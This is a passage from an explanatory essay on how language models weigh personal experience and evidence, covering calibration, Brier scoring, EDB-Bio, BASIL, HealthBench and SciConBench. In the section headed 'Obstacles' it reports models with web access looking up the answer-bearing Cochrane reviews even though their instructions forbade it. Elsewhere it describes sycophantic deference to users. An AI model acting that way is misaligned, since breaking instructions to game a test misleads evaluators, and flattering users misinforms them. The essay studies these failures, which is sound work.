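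The models gave hardly any extra credit to the better forecaster's claims about spirits. This could mean that they rated spirits as too unlikely for anyone's claims to matter. Guan therefore asked them to answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone believes in spirits, which made the spiritual explanations much more plausible to begin with. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster only 5 to 9 extra points on spirits, compared with 25 or 26 on natural causes. The gap between spirits and natural causes disappeared for Qwen, so its earlier result probably did come from rating spirits as so unlikely at the start.

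Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success, while keeping his record the same. The forecaster said he read a marked post in the water, had an intuitive sense of the river, or learned from a river spirit. The next table shows his advantage on hidden natural causes, such as the goat pens. It omits Sonnet because its intuition test was incomplete.

| Model | Marked post | Intuition | River spirit |
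|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.2 | −0.3 | −13.1 |

Haiku and Qwen lowered their trust in the forecaster at least as much for relying on intuition as for citing a spirit. They may have been reacting to the lack of a checkable method rather than to the supernatural. GPT-5 and DeepSeek lowered their trust more for the spirit than for intuition, so the spiritual content also affected their trust. The intuition figures come from one response per prompt, so small differences between the columns mean little.

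This matters for lived experience because people often can't explain how they know something. Some of the nurses who recognised infections in newborns could not at first say what they had noticed, yet their judgement was good. When someone has a track record, it should count for more than their explanation, at least for further judgements of the same kind. Guan's intuition figures are about what caused events in the village, where a missing method is a better reason for doubt. It would be more worrying if models also discounted an intuitive forecaster's next prediction about the river.

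All six models are older than the current leading ones. Guan used only eight pairs of explanations and collected numerical ratings, which may not match the advice the same models would give in conversation.

### First-hand reports that contain evidence

The man with the nightmares differs from the people in all these experiments. He is reporting on his own case, he has observed something no textbook contains, and the details affect how much a model should believe him. Shapira's users gave opinions about exam questions. The Pander Score excludes users who supply new evidence. Guan's forecasters have a track record on the river but describe no experience of the fever.

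Tests that seem to cover personal experience sometimes use hearsay instead. *CLINIC* (2025), which tests medical chatbots in several languages, includes messages from a layperson in a "personal experience tone", but its sample message begins "I heard vaccines don't work at all".

Two medical studies come closer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) rewrites diagnostic cases in the first person and adds patients' beliefs about the cause, some more plausible than others. Models adopted a condition the researchers had invented, and changed their diagnosis when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. They clearly deferred too much about the cause of the illness, where patients have the least authority. But the accounts contain more clinical detail than most patients would give, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes. The study also doesn't vary how well patients' observations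 support their beliefs.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models become less accurate when a patient describes the same case in their own words. One instruction it tests as a remedy is to ignore how patients describe their symptoms and focus on "objective clinical facts". This might remove distracting language, but a model that took it literally could also discard useful evidence, because a patient's description may be the only record that a rash had the outline of a watch strap or that an ache began before the patient took the first tablet.

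None of these studies changes what a person observed while keeping their confidence the same. For the man with the nightmares, that would mean comparing a model's answers when he reports a nightmare on three nights out of three, one out of three, or three out of three when he hadn't known there was cheese in his dinner. The answers should differ a great deal, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

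## Training and testing a model to give experience its due weight

A developer has to reward a model for weighing the man's three nightmares correctly, and ordinary training may not do that. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between answers, and those choices slightly favour answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues cite research showing that automated raters, which developers train to imitate people, share this preference.

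Even raters who disliked flattery would struggle to reward calibration, because they usually don't know how an open question will turn out. They also see one answer at a time, and calibration can only be judged across many answers.

Rewarding a model for being right can teach it to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a model earns points equal to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true, the honest answer of 30% earns 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 points on average, while answering 0% earns 0.70.

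### A score that honest probabilities minimise

The Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Suppose a claim has a chance *p* of being true and the forecaster answers *q*. The expected score is

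*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the second term on the right, which depends only on how predictable the claim is. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by stating the honest probability. For the claim with a 30% chance, answering 30% scores 0.21 on average, 50% scores 0.25 and 0% scores 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Another is the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

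The Brier score also combines the two skills an advisor needs. Over many forecasts it is approximately

calibration error − discrimination + base rate × (1 − base rate).

Discrimination is high when the claims a forecaster calls likely come true much more often than those the forecaster calls unlikely.

### Training on biological evidence

The closest worked example comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduced EDB-Bio, a set of 96,000 hypotheses. They cover three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells.

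Scientists had already tested every hypothesis directly, but the model's input leaves out the results of those tests. The input contains up to 16 related findings, such as what the same drug did in other cells, and the model outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true. In part of the test, the findings arrive one at a time and the model outputs a new probability after each.

The team then trained three versions of a model called Ibis0 from Qwen3, an open model. Two stated a probability in text, and their reward was 1 minus the squared error. The third, a classifier, produced a number directly and learned from the logarithmic score. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing gives 50%.

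| Model | Brier score | Average calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training, no reasoning | 0.334 | 31 points | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 26 points | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 24 points | 75% |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0 points | 50% |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 3 points | 73% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 3 points | 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 7 points | 82% |

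The two leading models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced, ranked hypotheses fairly well but scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In the formula above, Opus 5's ability to discriminate between true and false hypotheses improved its score by lowering it 0.05, but its calibration error raised the score by 0.08.

The model's probabilities were generally too low, which may be partly due to how the benchmark was built. Igoe's team selected hypotheses from unbalanced data so that half were true. A model that expects most such hypotheses to fail could be right about laboratory work and still give probabilities that are too low on this benchmark. But telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so the benchmark's base rate isn't the whole explanation.

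Training on the scoring rules brought the Brier scores of all three versions of Ibis0 below 0.25 in every field. Some of the withheld results had appeared as evidence elsewhere in the training data, which could have inflated the gain. Removing those cases, however, changed the trained models' average scores by at most 0.005.

### Overreacting to each new finding

A model can make good forecasts overall and still update poorly on individual findings. Igoe's team compared each change in a model's odds with the matching change in how often the hypotheses were true. They expressed the result as a slope, where 1 means the updates are the right size and a lower slope means they are too large.

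Every model overreacted to some extent. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3 before training and 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that answered without reasoning, with the leading models in between. If a model with a slope of 0.13 multiplies its odds by 10 in response to a finding, it should have multiplied them by about 1.3. With a slope of 0.89, it should have multiplied them by nearly 8. Models that answer in text also vary at random from one answer to the next, which makes their overreaction look somewhat worse than it is.

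The classifier had the best Brier score, but its slope was only 0.41. This matters for advisors because users supply details one at a time. A model that is accurate by the end of a long case history could still change its prediction too much when a user mentions the first alarming symptom.

The classifier also gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first. An advisor with this bias might answer differently depending on whether a man mentions his new tablets before or after his new exercise class. Igoe's team checked for it by putting the same findings in a different order, and a tester could reorder the details of a personal report just as easily.

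### Calibration transferred, but discrimination didn't

Nobody can train an advisor on every subject people will ask about. To test whether the improvements carry over to a new field, Igoe's team trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, depending on the field, but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. Its Brier scores on the three unfamiliar fields were 0.25, 0.23 and 0.30, so it clearly beat a constant prediction of 50%, which scores 0.25, in only one field.

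It makes sense that knowing about cancer cells doesn't help a model predict which genetic variants affect height. The transfer of calibration is more surprising, but Igoe and colleagues point out that half the hypotheses were true in every field. A model that had only learned to keep its answers near 50% would look fairly well calibrated in all three.

The accuracy of personal reports varies widely by subject. Among people who report muscle symptoms in their first year on a statin, the drug is the cause for about 1 in 15, while nearly everyone who blames a hot pan for a burn is right. A model that judged either kind of report by the other's base rate would make large mistakes. Developers would have to train the model on subjects with very different base rates and then test it on subjects left out of training.

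### What would differ for personal reports

The findings in EDB-Bio have a standard format, with an effect size and a measure of statistical significance. Personal reports have neither, and they come only from people who chose to make them. Ten posts about a remedy may also come from a single thread, whereas findings about a drug may come from separate experiments. Training on standardized findings would teach a model little about how to weigh reports that are self-selected or share a source.

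Correct answers are also harder to get. EDB-Bio has a direct result for every hypothesis, but hardly anyone learns whether a tablet caused a particular man's aches. Blinded trials partly solve this problem. In the 19 placebo-controlled statin trials, roughly 33,000 people reported muscle symptoms, and the records show who was taking the statin. A developer could show a model a participant's report and ask it to guess whether the person was taking the statin or the placebo.

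If the two groups were the same size, the probability that someone with an ordinary first-year ache was taking the statin would be about 52%, since 107 people on the statin had one for every 100 on placebo. For myopathy, it would be about 75%. A model that answered 90% for every ache would score about 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 52%. Trials would have to save participants' own words as well as a symptom code, and the method can't work for treatments that have no convincing placebo, such as exercise.

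An advisor can also ask questions, and Igoe's team tested a similar skill by letting models choose which experiment to look at next. Asking a model to pick the most informative one worked poorly, even with Ibis0. A much better method was to calculate how far each possible result would change Ibis0's probability, then choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The first experiment chosen this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a leading model.

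The same calculation could help an advisor choose between asking "When did the rash start?" and "What shape is it?" If the rash is under a watch strap, asking about its shape is probably more useful, because the answer could make the strap either much more or much less likely to be the cause.

### What existing tests reward

HealthBench is the best-known test of medical chatbots. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria. GPT-4.1 marks the responses, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

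Physicians can write criteria that give a model points for expressing doubt where they think it is appropriate, or for asking about a missing detail. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models, found that models still didn't reliably ask for missing context. Such criteria measure how well a single answer matches what doctors currently think a good answer contains, but not whether the things a model calls likely turn out to be true. A physician who trusted official advice in the summer of 2021 could have written a criterion that rewarded the false reassurance about COVID-19 vaccines and periods. HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, concentrates on clinicians' work, such as documentation and research, so it is further from patients' own accounts.

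*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a negotiation ending in a deal, and estimates that a certain concession is three times as likely if a deal is coming as if one isn't. After the concession, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a deal at 67%. If the model's new estimate is 85%, it has overreacted relative to its earlier estimates.

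The team then adds an opinion and attributes it to either a named third person or the user. The difference in results shows how much extra weight the model gives to a belief because the user holds it. Switching from a third person to the user roughly tripled the odds for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but raised them by only about 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Sycophancy didn't always make the answers less consistent. Some models reacted too weakly to evidence, and agreeing with the user moved them closer to the answer given by Bayes' rule. A test that scored only the final probability would have counted this as better reasoning.

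Atwell and colleagues also used two methods to train Llama to update consistently. One method cut the extra shift towards users' opinions by about 90%. Third parties' opinions had almost no effect on Llama before this training but much more afterwards, so the total shift towards a stated opinion fell by only a third. This is another sign that deference to users and responsiveness to other sources are hard to separate.

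Because BASIL needs no correct answers, researchers could use it on disputes that are still open, such as the one over graded exercise therapy. But a model can score well by updating its beliefs consistently even if those beliefs are inaccurate. For example, a model might start out 90% sure that full moons cause insomnia and think a bad night under a full moon is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. After one such night, it would get a perfect score for moving to about 95%, even though 90% was a bad starting point.

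A third test, SciConBench, measures how well models summarise research. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned Cochrane reviews into 9,214 questions. The benchmark splits a model's answer into separate facts, measures how many of them the review supports and how many of the review's conclusions the answer covers, and combines the two into a score from 0 to 1. An answer that repeats the reviewers' conclusions word for word scores 0.95.

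When the team blocked access to the reviews themselves, the best of the first models scored 0.337. In the September 2026 round, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores understate the models' accuracy, because a true statement that the review doesn't mention counts against the model. Many answers contained a contradiction, but they were also long. GPT-5.1, working from memory, produced about 47 facts per answer. Only 4% of those facts contradicted the review, but 77% of its answers contained at least one that did.

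Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of models' work and found errors of synthesis in 18, including answers that overstated evidence the reviewers had called "very uncertain". An advisor with this fault will give personal reports too little weight because it treats the studies as more conclusive than they are. SciConBench contains no personal reports, so it can't test for the opposite fault of giving them too much weight.

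| Test | Standard for a good answer | How a poor advisor could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Criteria written by physicians | Repeating a mistaken medical consensus |
| BASIL | The model's own probabilities | Reasoning consistently from a false belief |
| SciConBench | The conclusions of a Cochrane review | Ignoring what patients say |
| EDB-Bio | The result of a withheld experiment | Misjudging anything outside biology |

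### A proposed test built from settled cases

A better test of how models weigh experience could use old questions that research has since answered. This is a proposal, with no results yet. For each question, the model would get only the personal report and the research available on a date before the decisive study. The woman who wrote about her heavy period in April 2021 would make a good case, because the Norwegian studies came later.

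The test would need true and false reports that sound alike, because otherwise a model could do well by trusting calm, articulate people. Writers who don't know how the cases ended could rewrite every report to the same length and in the same tone. They would also write two more versions of each report. The first would make the person sound more certain without adding evidence, which should not change the probability the model assigns to the report being true. The second would add or remove an observation, such as a symptom that returned when the person was exposed to the suspected cause again, which should change that probability.

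The test would also score the parts of a report separately. Participant 45 in SAMSON felt worse in months with tablets, whether the tablets contained the statin or a placebo. Suppose this person had written to an advisor, "My legs ache every time I take these tablets, so it must be the statin."

| Part | Question for the model | What settles it | Answer for participant 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Does this person have the symptoms? | Daily scores | Yes |
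| Pattern | Are they worse in months with tablets? | Months with and without tablets | Yes |
| Cause | Is the statin worse than placebo? | Statin and placebo months | No |
| Advice | Stop, carry on or call the prescriber? | Expected cost of each choice | Call the prescriber |

A single overall score would hide whether a model was right about the symptom and the pattern because it believed everything in the message, or right about the cause because it dismissed everything. The Brier score can be used for the symptom, the pattern and the cause, but advice needs a different measure because good advice depends on what the person stands to lose.

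Most users will read sentences instead of percentages, so the test should score the model's sentences too. A model that gives a careful 40% when asked for a number, but writes "yes, that sounds like the statin", should fail. The AI judges that Botas and colleagues used for the Pander Score could score the sentences. In a check on 100 claims, ranging from plainly false to plainly true, the judges' typical estimate fell in the intended range 96.5% of the time.

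### Working the score on the 1963 drug reports

The anecdotes that Venning followed up show how the scoring would work for questions about cause. Of the 19 doubtful reports, later evidence confirmed seven. Counting the other 12 as false for now, a model that answered 5% to all of them would score

(7 × 0.95² + 12 × 0.05²) ÷ 19 = 0.33.

| Answer to every doubtful report | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 |
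| 37% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.57 |

A model that gives every report the same probability does best with 37%, the share that later evidence confirmed. Believing nearly every report does much worse than doubting nearly every one, but only because most of these reports went unconfirmed. The order reverses on the full set of 47 anecdotes, of which Venning counted 35 as correct. On that set, always answering 95% scores 0.23 and always answering 5% scores 0.67 (lower is better), so it isn't safe to trust every report or to doubt every report.

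A model does better still by distinguishing convincing reports from doubtful ones. Answering 95% to the 28 convincing reports and 37% to the 19 doubtful ones, instead of 74% to all 47, improves its score from 0.19 to 0.10. However, most of this improvement results from Venning's partly circular reasons for counting the 28 as correct.

The difference in score between answering 37% and 50% is less than 0.02, and with 19 reports chance could easily hide or reverse it. Detecting it reliably would take about 400 independent cases. Much larger faults, such as answering 95% to everything, would show up with far fewer.

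### Obstacles

Today's models have the outcomes of old cases in their training data, so a model that gives a high probability to the first report of a heart attack on the pill may be drawing on later studies instead of judging the report. Telling it to ignore those studies isn't enough. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes models with web access searching for the Cochrane reviews that contained the answers, although their instructions forbade it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved one review using an identification number it had memorised.

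Testers can reduce the problem by first asking each question without the personal report. They should drop any case where the model is already nearly certain, because that case can't show how the model weighs the report. In a similar check by Igoe's team, the trained classifier gave the correct answer on genetic links an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence. Changing the names of drugs would hide more of what the model already knows, but that would include legitimate knowledge, such as what related drugs do to the liver.

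Cases settled after a model's training ended make a better test, and SciConBench uses new reviews for this purpose. The only complete remedy is to record a model's answers to questions that are still open and score them when the results arrive. The blinded tests of assisted spelling now under way at Cambridge would suit this well. But some questions will take so long to settle, as the link between the pill and heart attacks did, that the developer will have replaced the model by then.

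Settled cases also differ from those that never get settled. Researchers are more likely to follow up a suspicion if it is alarming or easy to study, and famous cases tend to be those where the patients were right. Testers should therefore take every report from a defined source, such as all the first reports in certain journals in one year, instead of picking memorable cases. They could also pay for studies of a random sample of neglected reports. Neither method helps with questions that nobody will ever be able to answer, and a good score on settled cases is only indirect evidence of how well a model handles those questions.

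The labels can be wrong. If four of the 12 unconfirmed reactions from 1963 were real, answering 37% to the doubtful reports would score 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Testers should repeat the scoring under each reasonable set of labels and report any ranking that changes. Where experts still disagree, as they do about exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome, a yes-or-no label would only reward a model for agreeing with the testers. Those cases belong in a separate part of the test that checks consistency, as BASIL does. Asking a model to guess which tablet someone took in a blinded trial avoids the problem, because the trial keeps a record of who took which.

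Finally, a model's probability estimate can score well and still lead to bad advice. Suppose a man on a statin has muscle pain that has a 3% chance of being an emergency, and the model estimates 0.5%. This error adds only 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. But if missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the doctor, he should go whenever the chance is above 1%, and the model's estimate would keep him at home.

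Scoring the advice by its expected harm would catch this. If a visit counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 100, sending him to the doctor has an expected harm of 1 and keeping him at home has an expected harm of 3. These values vary between people, so the test should state them in some cases and reward the model for asking about them in others. Even if the advice scores well, a reader may stop at "probably harmless" and miss the sentence about dark urine. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to show the answers to real people and ask what they would do next.
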